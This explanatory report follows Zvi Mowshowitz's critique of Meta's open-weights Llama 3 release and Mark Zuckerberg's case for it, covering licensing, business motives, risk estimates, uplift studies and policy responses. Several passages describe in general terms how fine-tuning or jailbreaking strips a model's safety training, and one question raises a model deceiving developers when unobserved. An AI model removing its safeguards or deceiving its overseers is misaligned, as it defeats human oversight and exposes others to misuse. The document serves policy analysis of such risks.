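# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Meta's Llama 3 release and Mark Zuckerberg's case for open weights

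## April 2024: Llama 3 and Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing it

Llama 3 is Meta's family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Meta released the first two models for anyone to download on 18 April 2024. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's co-founder and chief executive, defended this policy in *Mark Zuckerberg*, a 78-minute interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He gave his commercial reasons, discussed the dangers, and said he expected a shortage of electric power to slow the whole field.

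Four days later Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who covers AI on his blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, published a long review of the interview and the models. He judged these two models safe to release, but objected to Zuckerberg's reasoning and its conclusions.

### Weights, and why a release is final

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, calculating each from the tokens before it. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, so a "70B" model has 70 billion. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

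In April 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their strongest models private. Outsiders could use these closed models only through the developer's service. The developer of an open-weights model publishes the weights for download, usually without the training data. Zuckerberg calls this "open source", a term from software, where programmers publish their code for others to read and change. Llama 3 does not meet a strict definition of the term. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3* entry lists the training data as undisclosed and the weights as available only on request.

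In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is then further training on a small amount of data to change how the model behaves, for instance so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Safety training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model too. Training it on examples in which it complies with harmful requests can weaken its tendency to refuse while leaving its knowledge intact. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, both fine-tuning and jailbreaking (wording a request to get past the refusals) can defeat a model's built-in safeguards. Llama 3 users could even skip the fine-tuning, because Meta also published the pre-trained versions, which had not gone through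 instruction and safety tuning.

If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can fix the flaw for every user at once or switch the model off. It can do neither for copies of a model that the public has downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes sharing weights as irreversible because nobody can roll back all existing copies, and a developer who issues a corrected version cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. Companies that have built products on the weights also inherit the flaws. The developer therefore has to judge the model's safety correctly by the day of release, allowing for whatever people may later learn to do with it.

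### What Meta released, and on what terms

The two Llama 3 models released in April 2024 had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In its launch post, Meta (2024) reported training them on more than 15 trillion tokens of publicly available text, seven times as much as for Llama 2, released in July 2023. By the usual rule for getting the most out of a training budget, an 8B model needs only about 200 billion tokens. Meta used about 75 times that amount and found that the model kept improving. A larger model would have reached the same quality with less training, but it would have cost more to run for each query, and Meta has an unusually large number of users. Zuckerberg told Patel that even the 70B model was still learning at the end of training. Meta stopped because it wanted the chips for work on Llama 4.

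The gains over Llama 2 were large. Meta's model card reports scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects. The pre-trained 8B model scored 66.6 per cent, close to the 69.7 per cent scored by the largest Llama 2, which is almost nine times its size. The 70B model scored 79.5 per cent before fine-tuning and 82.0 per cent after it.

A third model, with 405 billion parameters, was still in training. Zuckerberg said it scored around 85 on the same test and hoped to release it later in the year. But Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*, reported that Meta would decide whether and how to release it after safety testing. Meta released it that July with the paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

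Meta's launch post described a "system-level approach" to safety. Testers inside and outside the company had tried to get harmful answers from the fine-tuned models, including answers on chemical, biological and cyber risks, and Meta had used the results in safety training. It relied on developers building products on Llama for the remaining safeguards. Meta gave them Llama Guard 2, a separate model that screens requests and replies, and Code Shield, which filters insecure code, and recommended that they check all inputs and outputs.

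The licence allowed free use, copying and modification, with some unusual limits. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. A company that passed that number later was unaffected. The licence also banned uses such as weapons development, malware and fraud, and banned using Llama 3 or its output to improve any other large language model. Fortune (2023) had reported that the Llama 2 licence also contained the user limit and the ban on improving rival models. If Meta ended the licence of someone who broke the terms, that person had to delete the weights, but Meta had no way to delete them itself.

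Zuckerberg said the user limit was aimed at cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which might host Llama and charge their customers for it. He said Meta did not want to stop them but wanted them to "come talk to us" about a share of the revenue. He did not know how significant that income would be and said it was not the main thing Meta was doing.

### The business case

If resale fees were a side matter, Meta needed some other reason to give the models away. Patel asked whether Meta would still publish a future model that cost $10 billion to develop and passed every safety test. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg answered, and he described several ways it might help.

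One of Zuckerberg's reasons was to reduce the cost of running the models. He cited as a precedent the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres. Much of the industry settled on Meta's server design and suppliers organised their production around it, so volumes rose and prices fell for everyone, including Meta. He put Meta's savings in the billions. He hoped engineers elsewhere would similarly find ways to run Llama at lower cost, which Meta would then adopt.

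He attached rough numbers to this. Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps a hundred billion or more. If outside improvements made that spending 10 per cent more efficient, the saving would run to "billions or tens of billions". At the round figure of $100 billion:

saving = 10% × $100 billion = $10 billion

A 10 per cent saving on $100 billion of spending would cover the whole cost of Patel's hypothetical model. If Meta spent only $50 billion, or saved only 5 per cent, it would recover half the cost.

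The 10 per cent was an illustration, and Zuckerberg did not estimate how much outsiders would really contribute. His calculation also leaves out the fees Meta might have earned by selling access to a closed Llama, and the help that competitors get from a strong free model. Meta would have spent the $10 billion anyway because it wanted the model for its own products, so publishing is worthwhile if the saving exceeds those two losses. Zuckerberg touched on the help to competitors when he said that, with other competitive models available, Meta would not be "giving away some kind of crazy advantage".

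Zuckerberg also wanted Meta to be independent of other companies' platforms. Apple and Google control the software on nearly all mobile phones, and he resented the money they took from Meta's apps and, even more, their power to block features. He said Apple had several times refused to let Meta launch something. He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would gain the same power over anyone building on AI. Training its own model would protect Meta from that, and publishing it would also protect other developers, who he thought did not want those companies controlling what they built either.

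Zuckerberg also expected outside developers to contribute more than cost savings. In 2024, outsiders could do little fine-tuning of the leading closed models, and generally none of the biggest ones. With Llama's weights, developers could adapt the model to particular uses and connect it to their own tools. He declined to guess what they would come up with, because Meta would already be building anything it could foresee. He hoped somebody would make much smaller versions, with one or two billion parameters or even half a billion, for simple jobs such as sorting incoming questions, while Meta was using its own chips for the 405B model.

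All of this rested on a distinction between infrastructure and product. Zuckerberg said Meta publishes low-level technology but not Instagram's code. He grouped Llama with databases and caching systems, which Meta can share with everyone because it earns its money from the applications built on top. He might stop giving Llama away if the model became "more of the product itself", since Meta would then be turning its own product into a commodity, which he called a "trickier economic calculation". As far as he could see in April 2024, the industry was not in that position.

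Zuckerberg knew that investors expected him to abandon openness eventually. He compared them to the Romans before Augustus, who, he said, understood peace only as the interval before the next attack. He said people similarly saw openness only as a stage before a company made its technology proprietary, and could not imagine it as a lasting way to do business.

### The safety case

Zuckerberg said concentrated AI might prove as dangerous as widespread AI, the usual worry about open models. He thought it "probably also pretty bad" for one institution to have an AI far more powerful than everyone else's. His main worry was that an untrustworthy actor, which could be a hostile government or a company, would have a very strong system.

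He illustrated this with computer security. All software contains holes that nobody has found yet. Someone who travelled back a year or two with today's knowledge of those holes could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI might be able to do much the same. Open-source software has provided much of society's defence against such holes. Many people inspect the code and try to break it, which exposes faults, and the fixes spread to banks, hospitals and government offices rather than staying in one company's products. If AI spread the same way, with wide use hardening each generation, the systems would keep one another in check. He therefore thought the best protection against a dangerous actor with a powerful AI was a good open model that becomes the standard.

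Patel said he would prefer that future if it worked out, but asked how open models would stop somebody from causing mayhem with one. Zuckerberg answered that an attacker with a weaker AI will succeed less often against a system that a stronger AI protects. Patel asked whether bioweapons were like that. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg said, and he agreed that people who worry about bioweapons have good reason to. He said a developer could try to keep certain knowledge out of the training data, but there "could be a risk" if a sufficiently bad actor appeared and no other AI could understand the threat and counter him.

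Patel had earlier raised the problem of fine-tuning in the same context. He imagined a model that could look at a photograph of a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. He thought current models were very far from this, but if safety training was the only barrier, somebody could remove it. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied. He said most people would use the model as it came, but some would act in bad faith and try to strip out the protections. He considered this a real issue that had to be weighed against the danger of concentration.

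Patel asked what Zuckerberg would do if a model in training lied to its developers because it believed they were not watching. Zuckerberg said Meta was mostly seeing hallucination, meaning false statements made without any apparent aim, and wondered how to tell it apart from deception. The deception that worried him most was people using AI to generate misinformation and spread it through Meta's networks. He said that governments that interfere in elections learn from each technique Meta blocks and return with another. Meta would stay ahead as long as its AI systems improved faster than theirs, and he believed it was winning.

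Zuckerberg said Meta would withhold a model if it showed "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg found it hard to give one in the abstract, because any product can behave badly and the company can often contain the damage. He would look for behaviour that Meta could not mitigate. In its work on social media, Meta had learned to sort harm into 18 or 19 categories and build systems to detect each, and he expected a similar classification for AI to emerge with time. He said outside researchers would help, since they could study the open models too. He was optimistic that Meta could go on releasing its models for the foreseeable future.

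Near the end, Patel returned to the point, saying that other laboratories had written down concrete findings that would rule out an open release, or even any deployment, and that he wished Meta had such a framework. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" but did not commit to one. Meta concentrated on the risk of models helping people commit violence or fraud. He guessed that such everyday harms would remain the main problem for the next generation of models and maybe the one after that, and he did not want more speculative dangers to draw effort away from preventing them.

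### The energy argument

Deciding separately for each release works only if capability rises in steps small enough for Meta to examine. Zuckerberg thought it would, mainly because of physical constraints.

Zuckerberg said that a shortage of GPUs, the processors that train and run the models, had limited AI for several years. Even companies with plenty of money could not buy as many as they wanted. By April 2024 the shortage was easing, and a number of companies were planning to invest very large sums. He expected them to run short of energy before more investment stopped being worthwhile.

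Money does not solve that problem quickly, because new power plants need government permits, as do the transmission lines that carry their output across private and public land. Zuckerberg spoke of "many years of lead time". When Patel asked whether a trillion dollars would remove the obstacle, Zuckerberg said the constraint was time. Meta would probably build bigger clusters of processors if it could get the power.

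Zuckerberg said that many data centres drew 50 or 100 megawatts, and a big one might draw 150. Companies were filling entire data centres of that size with equipment to train the largest model they could. The next step was 300 or 500 megawatts, then a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), which he compared to using a sizeable nuclear power plant only to train a model. Nobody had built a gigawatt data centre yet, and he said it would happen, "but it's not going to be next year". Patel mentioned a 950-megawatt Amazon site, which Zuckerberg was unsure about, and asked whether developers could spread training over several sites. Zuckerberg left that open.

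Patel also suggested that models might get around the bottleneck by each generating better training data for the next, perhaps in a country with a lot of computing power and a copy of Llama. Zuckerberg accepted that this could work within the limits of a given architecture. But he said an 8B model would not teach itself to match the best models of several hundred billion parameters, which also incorporate new research, and that those larger models would be limited by the available chips and energy.

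He concluded that a jump from "somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight" was unlikely. He expected AI to matter about as much as the invention of computing and to change the world over a couple of decades, giving people time "to acclimate a bit".

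## April 2024: Mowshowitz's objections and forecasts

Mowshowitz called the decision to publish the weights of the 8B and 70B models "highly reasonable" and put the danger they added to human survival at "essentially epsilon", meaning close to zero. He wrote that no release is perfectly safe, just as driving isn't, so he preferred to ask how much risk a release carries. He also found Zuckerberg nuanced and thoughtful for most of the interview. Mowshowitz worried about the release's effect on later decisions, when the models would be more capable and Meta still could not take them back.

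### Whether safety belongs to the model or the product

In its documents for Llama 3, Meta treated safety largely as a matter for whoever builds a product on the model. The model card describes systems with safeguards that fit "the use case and audience". A good argument for this approach is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it. A program that scans a network for weak points, for example, helps both the network's owner and an attacker. A model that refuses too readily is also a worse product. On its *Responsible AI* pages, Meta gave "How do I kill a computer program?" as a question that a model should answer, and said Llama 3 would wrongly refuse such questions much less often than Llama 2.

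Mowshowitz answered that this approach protects against only some of the people who will have the model. He divided users into three groups. The first wants to offer Llama responsibly, as Meta does in its own apps. Meta's safety training and filters can serve this group, and he assumed Meta had probably done that work well enough. The second uses a service that still has its safeguards and tries to talk the model out of them. He thought of opening a prediction market on whether anyone would jailbreak Meta's chatbot, then found that someone had apparently jailbroken it already. He did not blame Meta for this, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not prevent jailbreaks either.

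Mowshowitz assumed that Meta had no plan for people who download the weights and want no safeguards. Users can remove safety training from open weights by further fine-tuning, as Zuckerberg conceded, and those who lack the skill can download a copy that someone else has altered. Llama Guard and Code Shield do not help, because they are separate programs that such users can leave out. "The hope is purely that the full power is not that dangerous," Mowshowitz wrote, adding that it might not be that dangerous. In a follow-up that July, *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), he argued that a safety test of an open model should therefore measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

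New America's *Responsible Use*, written about Llama 2, noted that Meta was placing great trust in developers and that even the best-intentioned might struggle to act responsibly.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the newsletter AI Snake Oil had gone further than Meta in their post "AI safety is not a model property". A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

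One such measure, which Zuckerberg had mentioned to Patel, is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Fine-tuning can bring back an ability that safety training has suppressed, but it has to teach the model anything it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats, then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on that kind of text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

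This partly answers Mowshowitz. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. They were also about one sixtieth the size of the 405B Llama, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge. Filtering also helps little when the dangerous ability is the same as the useful one, as with writing persuasive messages or finding faults in software.

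### The missing threshold

Zuckerberg had said that Meta would withhold a model after a "qualitative change" in its abilities, but he gave no example of one. Mowshowitz considered this the main gap in the interview, because listeners could not tell what Zuckerberg would count as a sign of catastrophic danger or what Meta would do if it saw one.

Mowshowitz suspected that Zuckerberg did not expect AI to develop dangerous capabilities. Ate-a-Pi, a pseudonymous commentator on Twitter, had pointed out that Zuckerberg never expects the AI itself to be the product. Mowshowitz saw the same assumption in many advocates of open weights, who in his view do not really believe AI will become much more capable. If that is right, the two men might set the threshold in nearly the same place and disagree mainly about whether a model will soon cross it. Mowshowitz thought this was all the more reason to state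 the threshold explicitly.

A company that believes the threshold is far away gives up little by stating where it is. Setting a threshold does not require a complete list of possible harms, which Zuckerberg thought nobody could write in advance. Meta could have named one or two capabilities, such as Patel's example of helping somebody grow smallpox, and used its judgement for everything else.

A reader of the review suggested instead requiring developers to offer a model through their own service for some time before publishing its weights. The reply in the comments was that this would be better than nothing, but that developers would learn little if the safeguards stayed on throughout. The decision to publish depends on how the model behaves without safeguards, which such a trial would not show.

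### Losing the defender's lead

Zuckerberg had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that improving AI gradually catches up with hate speech on Meta's networks, because "people aren't getting better at being racist". He said that fighting election interference, however, depends on Meta keeping its lead over the attackers. Mowshowitz asked what would happen to that lead if Meta gave those attackers the same model.

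When attackers and defenders have equally good AI, defenders can still win if recognising a scam or fake account is easier than creating a convincing one. But attackers choose where and how to strike, and Mowshowitz worried that in many places recognition would no longer be easier. He thought email, web search and social media could suffer, with some of the biggest problems perhaps on Facebook and Instagram. He rejected as "insane" Ate-a-Pi's suggestion that an open release would make moderation easier for Meta by letting others work on it too.

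Zuckerberg's argument that wide use hardens systems applies to some attacks better than others. If a defender uses AI to find a hole in a program and closes it, an attacker with the same AI gains nothing from finding the hole later. A flood of scam messages can't be fixed this way, because the attacker can always write new ones. In the July follow-up, Mowshowitz also argued that Linux, the open-source operating system, was a poor precedent for open weights. Linux users want their systems to be safe, and a mistake mostly hurts the user who made it, who can then fix it. Someone who strips the safeguards from an AI may want the unsafe version, and other people may bear the harm.

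Mowshowitz agreed that Meta's computing power and long experience of moderation would remain advantages after a release, but doubted that they would be enough against opponents with equal models. He did welcome the chance that a release would expose any such weaknesses in society early, while there was still time to adjust and to avoid releasing something stronger. On this point he was close to Zuckerberg.

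### Who would gain from the largest model

Mowshowitz expected the 405B model to matter much more than the two smaller ones. Its early test scores were similar to those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, and he classed it as "4-level", meaning about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. He worked out who would win and lose if Meta published it while the best closed models were at most half a generation ahead. He stressed that he could guess the direction of these effects but not their size.

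Mowshowitz expected Meta to gain recruits and reputation if its model was the first of its class with open weights. Companies building on it would save money, scientists would get a cheaper tool, and private users would have full control of a strong model. But he named China and its companies as the obvious big winners, along with every other rival of the United States and every non-state group. They could run the model themselves and use it to help train better ones.

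Mowshowitz counted OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic among the losers, since they would have to compete with a free model, and he thought smaller laboratories might fare worse. He compared the release to predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out competitors) "in a zero marginal cost world". A reader objected that, unlike copying ordinary software, running a large model costs money for each query. A closed developer that can run its model more cheaply could therefore still compete on price.

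Mowshowitz also thought the licence would disadvantage American companies, because Meta could enforce its terms against them, while a foreign competitor could ignore them and dare Meta to act. His worry about payments applied to few firms, because almost all American companies fell below the licence's user limit. The ban on using Llama's output to improve other language models was a bigger handicap, because it bound every licensee and he expected improving other models to be one of the main uses of the 405B model. Meta's usage rules were also hard to enforce abroad. When Reuters later reported that the Chinese military had used Llama, Meta could only answer that the use was unauthorised, according to Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*.

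### How safe is "99.9 per cent"?

Mowshowitz judged that releasing the weights of a 4-level model was more than 99 per cent but less than 99.9 per cent safe from direct danger, compared with a world in which nobody ever did so. He put the figure above 99.9 per cent when the comparison was with a world in which other developers would publish similar models anyway.

The first figure counts all the harm that open models of this class might cause. The second counts only what Meta's release adds, for instance because it arrives a few months before somebody else's. Suppose the total risk is 0.5 per cent and nine tenths of it would have come from other releases in any case:

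risk added by Meta = 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%

The same release is then 99.5 per cent safe on the first comparison and 99.95 per cent safe on the second, which fits both of his ranges.

Mowshowitz did not say which harms the remaining fraction of a per cent covers, however, and his figures mean little without that definition. A 0.5 per cent chance of a serious wave of fraud might be acceptable for a useful technology, but the same chance of killing everyone would amount to 40 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. He clearly did not mean extinction, because he called the direct danger to human survival especially low and expected only "some nastiness on the edges".

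Small risks also add up. If developers make 20 releases, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing the harm, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

With 100 releases the risk is about 9.5 per cent. Comparing each release with the others can hide even more. If five companies are all ready to publish equally capable models, each can truthfully claim that its own release adds almost nothing, given the other four, yet together they create the whole 0.5 per cent risk. Every release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, slightly stronger one, so many small steps can add up to a large increase in capability without any single step looking large.

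Mowshowitz considered the indirect dangers more important than the direct ones, but his percentages do not include them. In the July follow-up, he worried that open weights would help America's rivals, pressure other developers to proceed when it is unsafe, and create a habit of openness that would be hard to break once a model was dangerous.

### The marginal-risk alternative

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a more systematic way to judge a release. They also ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Their analysis has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

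- specify the threat, meaning who would do what and how
- analyse the existing risk without open models
- analyse the existing defences against it
- present evidence of how much open weights add
- analyse how hard it would be to defend against the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

Criminals can use a model to write fraudulent emails, but they already send such emails without open models, and spam filters and bank checks already stop some of them. Better spelling alone is therefore weak evidence of added harm. The analyst needs evidence that open weights lead to more successful frauds, and then has to judge whether the filters can catch up.

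This method defines harm, which Mowshowitz does not do when he gives his percentages. It also avoids part of the problem of the five companies, because the analyst starts from a world without open models and so cannot excuse one release by pointing to the next. When Kapoor and colleagues used it to examine earlier research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models add. They also list benefits that any fair judgement should include, including innovation, competition, transparency and a wider spread of decision-making power.

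The two approaches lead to the same conclusion about the 8B and 70B models but would differ on a future model with uncertain dangers. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence for a specific threat before anyone concludes that open weights make it worse. Mowshowitz worried about threats that nobody has specified yet and that might come to light only after the release. But a developer can never rule out every unknown danger, so it could use his caution as a reason to withhold anything. A written threshold would have to state how much evidence of safety a developer should have before an irreversible step, and neither approach settles this.

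### Accept, manage or prevent

Mowshowitz compared the choice about open models to the one a society faces when a pandemic approaches. It can let the pandemic happen, try to manage its effects, or suppress it at the start. With Covid-19, he wrote, people found both letting it happen and suppressing it unacceptable, tried to manage it, and did badly. For open models, letting it happen would mean trusting that competition among all the users and their AIs works out well, and he was not optimistic about that.

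Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who broadly favours openness, had proposed managing the risks of released models. As Mowshowitz understood the proposal, society should make sure it can withstand whatever these models can do, starting by securing large computing facilities against rogue users and rogue AIs. A dangerous model without much computing power could then do only limited damage.

Mowshowitz welcomed Critch's proposal as the right kind of debate but thought it would be harder to carry out than preventing the release. He reasoned that a government would need all the control over data centres that prevention requires, and more. A rogue AI might spread its work over many small machines, so the government might end up monitoring personal computers and even phones. He also doubted that anyone would secure the data centres properly. His comparison leaves out that Critch's approach would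 still offer some protection if prevention failed because a foreign developer published a dangerous model or thieves stole the weights of a closed one.

Mowshowitz inferred that if energy really was the limit, as Zuckerberg forecast, suppression was "a very practical option", more so than he had thought before. A training site that needs so much power is hard to hide, and few companies could build one. Zuckerberg had argued that the same limit would give society time to adapt. Both conclusions depend on advanced training still needing very large sites. An energy shortage would also do little to limit the use of a model after its release, since running a copy takes far less power than training the original.

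Mowshowitz also objected to a style of argument he associated with Nora Belrose, an AI researcher less sceptical of open models than he was. In this argument, if removing something that worsens a problem would not solve the problem, then the problem is no reason to remove it. He thought the opposite was usually true unless somebody had a real solution. For example, halving a 10 per cent danger removes five percentage points, but if another remedy has already reduced the danger to 1 per cent, halving it removes only half a point. He added that much of ordinary safety depends on harmful acts being troublesome to plan and on most people never thinking of them, and that a capable AI assistant could weaken both barriers.

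### What he predicted

Mowshowitz predicted that the 8B and 70B models would cause nothing catastrophic and that everyday misuse would stay manageable. He expected people to soon publish versions with all the safety precautions removed. He also thought the two models would become the usual starting point for fine-tuning, and that people would improve them substantially, at least for particular uses. Some customers would switch from closed models, but he expected the change to be incremental.

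Mowshowitz thought OpenAI would probably have a better product than the 405B model by the time Meta published it. He also thought the release would push every leading developer to move faster, perhaps with less attention to safety checks. He doubted that Meta would use a model so expensive to run in its own products. He expected Meta's AI features to be mostly a good experience for users, with regular alarming news stories. He also thought investors were badly underrating AI. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just fallen 10 per cent without any direct news to explain the drop, and he called the selling "foolish".

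The writer Daniel Jeffries had named GPT-5, OpenAI's expected next major model, as the test of whether progress was slowing. Mowshowitz agreed that an especially strong or weak GPT-5 would be very informative. He warned against treating a long wait as proof of a slowdown if OpenAI released smaller improvements in the meantime, and he did not expect strong evidence before 2025.

Mowshowitz's least certain forecast was about Llama 4. When Llama 2 came out, he had said that Llama 4 was the model he worried about releasing with open weights, and he had not changed his mind. He asked himself whether releasing it would be fine, answered "Probably", and noted his lack of confidence.

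## July 2024 to spring 2025: the largest Llama 3, a written risk policy and Llama 4

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, which consisted of the 405B model and updated 8B and 70B models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta rated the 405B model on a par with GPT-4 across a variety of tasks and close to the best models of the day.

Researchers estimate the computation needed to train such a model with a simple rule. Each parameter costs about six arithmetic operations per token of training text: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Meta trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens:

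6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta gives the same figure and says it is almost 50 times the computation used to train the largest Llama 2. In his July follow-up, *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Mowshowitz noted that earlier leading models had used a similar amount. It was too little for the model to be covered by SB 1047, a California AI safety bill then under debate.

Mowshowitz had predicted in April that OpenAI would probably have a better product by the time the 405B model came out. He concluded that both OpenAI and Anthropic did, and for ordinary use he preferred GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's own comparisons, in which people chose between two models' answers, were more favorable to the 405B model. It lost clearly to GPT-4o but did about as well as Claude.

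At two bytes per weight, the 405B model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so few people could run it themselves. Mowshowitz expected it to be used mainly for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Zuckerberg was promoting the same use, and Meta was recruiting partners to help customers with it. Llama 3.1's updated licence had evidently removed or greatly narrowed the April ban on using Llama's output to improve other language models, since Zuckerberg was now recommending distillation.

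### Did the model help attackers?

Meta ran two studies of "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from having the model. The cyberattack study used 62 volunteers from Meta, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each volunteer first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty using the internet and the 405B model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

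A study of this size can detect only a large effect. Suppose half of the 31 novices complete some phase of the attack unaided. If the two stages were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference between them would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 31) ≈ 0.25

The novices' success rate could then rise from 50 to 70 per cent without the increase being statistically significant. Testing the same people twice narrows the margin, by an amount that depends on how consistently each person performs. Because everyone had the model in the second stage, improvement from practice could also be mistaken for help from the model, while a slightly harder second challenge could hide real help. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have separated these effects.

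Meta also had the models attack a vulnerable computer without human help. They found open ports and services efficiently, but all 20 attempts by the 70B model and all 23 by the 405B failed to break in. After 23 failures, the 405B's true success rate could still be as high as 12 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a fictitious one. The teams had either no scientific training or a moderate amount. Control teams used only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, calculation software and hundreds of relevant papers. Specialists scored how well each plan dealt with acquiring, producing, weaponizing and delivering the agent. Plans written with Llama were not significantly better than the control teams' plans, and Meta judged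 the risk from a release to be low.

Meta reported an analysis to check that the study had enough teams but did not say how many there were, so a reader cannot work out how large an effect the study might have missed. The study also measured planning on paper, which might not capture a model's help in rescuing a failing experiment, as in Patel's smallpox example.

Mowshowitz thought testers should first remove a model's safety training, but Meta does not mention doing so in its account of the two studies. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, said his team could strip the safety training from the 70B model in minutes for 50 cents. Mowshowitz still thought the 405B model was more than 99 per cent likely to be safe enough, but he based this on experience with other GPT-4-class models and gave Meta's tests little credit.

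His forecast that Llama 3 would not cause a catastrophe has held up, since a catastrophe would have been hard to miss. His forecast that everyday misuse would remain manageable is harder to check, because Meta cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Ladish said in July 2024 that most real attacks he knew of had used GPT-4, because attackers also want the best model available. He thought the 405B model might be the first open model attackers would prefer, since it came close to GPT-4 and they could train it not to refuse.

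### Zuckerberg's letter and the argument about theft

Zuckerberg published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* with the release. Much of it repeated what he had told Patel, but he now predicted that open models would become the industry standard, as Linux had among operating systems. He also distinguished unintentional from intentional harm. He again relied on outside inspection to address unintentional harm. He argued that larger institutions can use AI running on a greater scale to defend themselves against individuals and small groups who intend harm.

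Zuckerberg argued that keeping American models closed would not keep them from hostile states, because China is good at espionage and would steal the weights anyway. He said secrecy would mostly deprive companies and friendly countries of the technology, and that America's advantage lay in openness.

Mowshowitz agreed that security at the leading AI companies was "woefully inadequate" but thought the companies should improve it. He quoted Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, who pointed out that a thief keeps a stolen model secret, while a published model also reaches every criminal group and every other government. Heim added that weights are easier to protect than code or research ideas, because it is hard to smuggle out hundreds of gigabytes.

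Mowshowitz drew another conclusion from Zuckerberg's claim that no developer can keep its weights secret. If Zuckerberg is right, any dangerous model that an American company trains will reach America's enemies, so the time to stop it is before training. His premise therefore supports open release only for models that would be safe in anyone's hands. The 405B model met that condition, as far as either man could tell.

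Mowshowitz expected the release to do little direct harm and much everyday good. He worried more that it would help America's rivals, and most of all about the precedent it set. In April Zuckerberg had said there were models he would withhold, but the letter did not mention catastrophic risk, even to dismiss it. Mowshowitz concluded that Meta would keep publishing its models until somebody stopped it. He said he would have considered the release good overall if Zuckerberg had committed to a reasonable policy for later models, even one with a distant limit.

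Mowshowitz acknowledged that this might be "Cheap Talk" that Zuckerberg would drop once he had a reason to hold something back. A year later, Zuckerberg did write that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

### Washington chooses to wait

A week after the release, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised the White House on open weights. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA (2024) considered restricting open weights, actively promoting them, or monitoring for specific risks while building up the ability to respond. It recommended monitoring, advised against restrictions "at this time", and wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some classes of model later.

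The agency based this on how little anyone knew. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that its report offers "relatively little insight" into future models. The agency also thought that measuring the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even if someone could predict exactly how capable the models would become.

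The advice suited the models of 2024, which Mowshowitz did not want to restrict either. But a government that finds evidence of danger in a published model can block only the next one. Monitoring therefore depends on capability rising in small steps and on warning signs appearing before serious harm, as does Zuckerberg's policy of judging each release separately.

### Military researchers in China

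On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a military question-answering model for gathering and processing intelligence. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. Dawn's reprint of the Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), identifies the base model as the 13B version of Llama 2. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) also names Llama 2, but it describes a model with a training set of one trillion tokens and a research paper from February 2023, which fits the original Llama. Either way, the model was older and far smaller than the 405B.

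The researchers fine-tuned it on 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But those trillions are used in pre-training, which Meta had already paid for, so published weights are useful to a group with a small budget.

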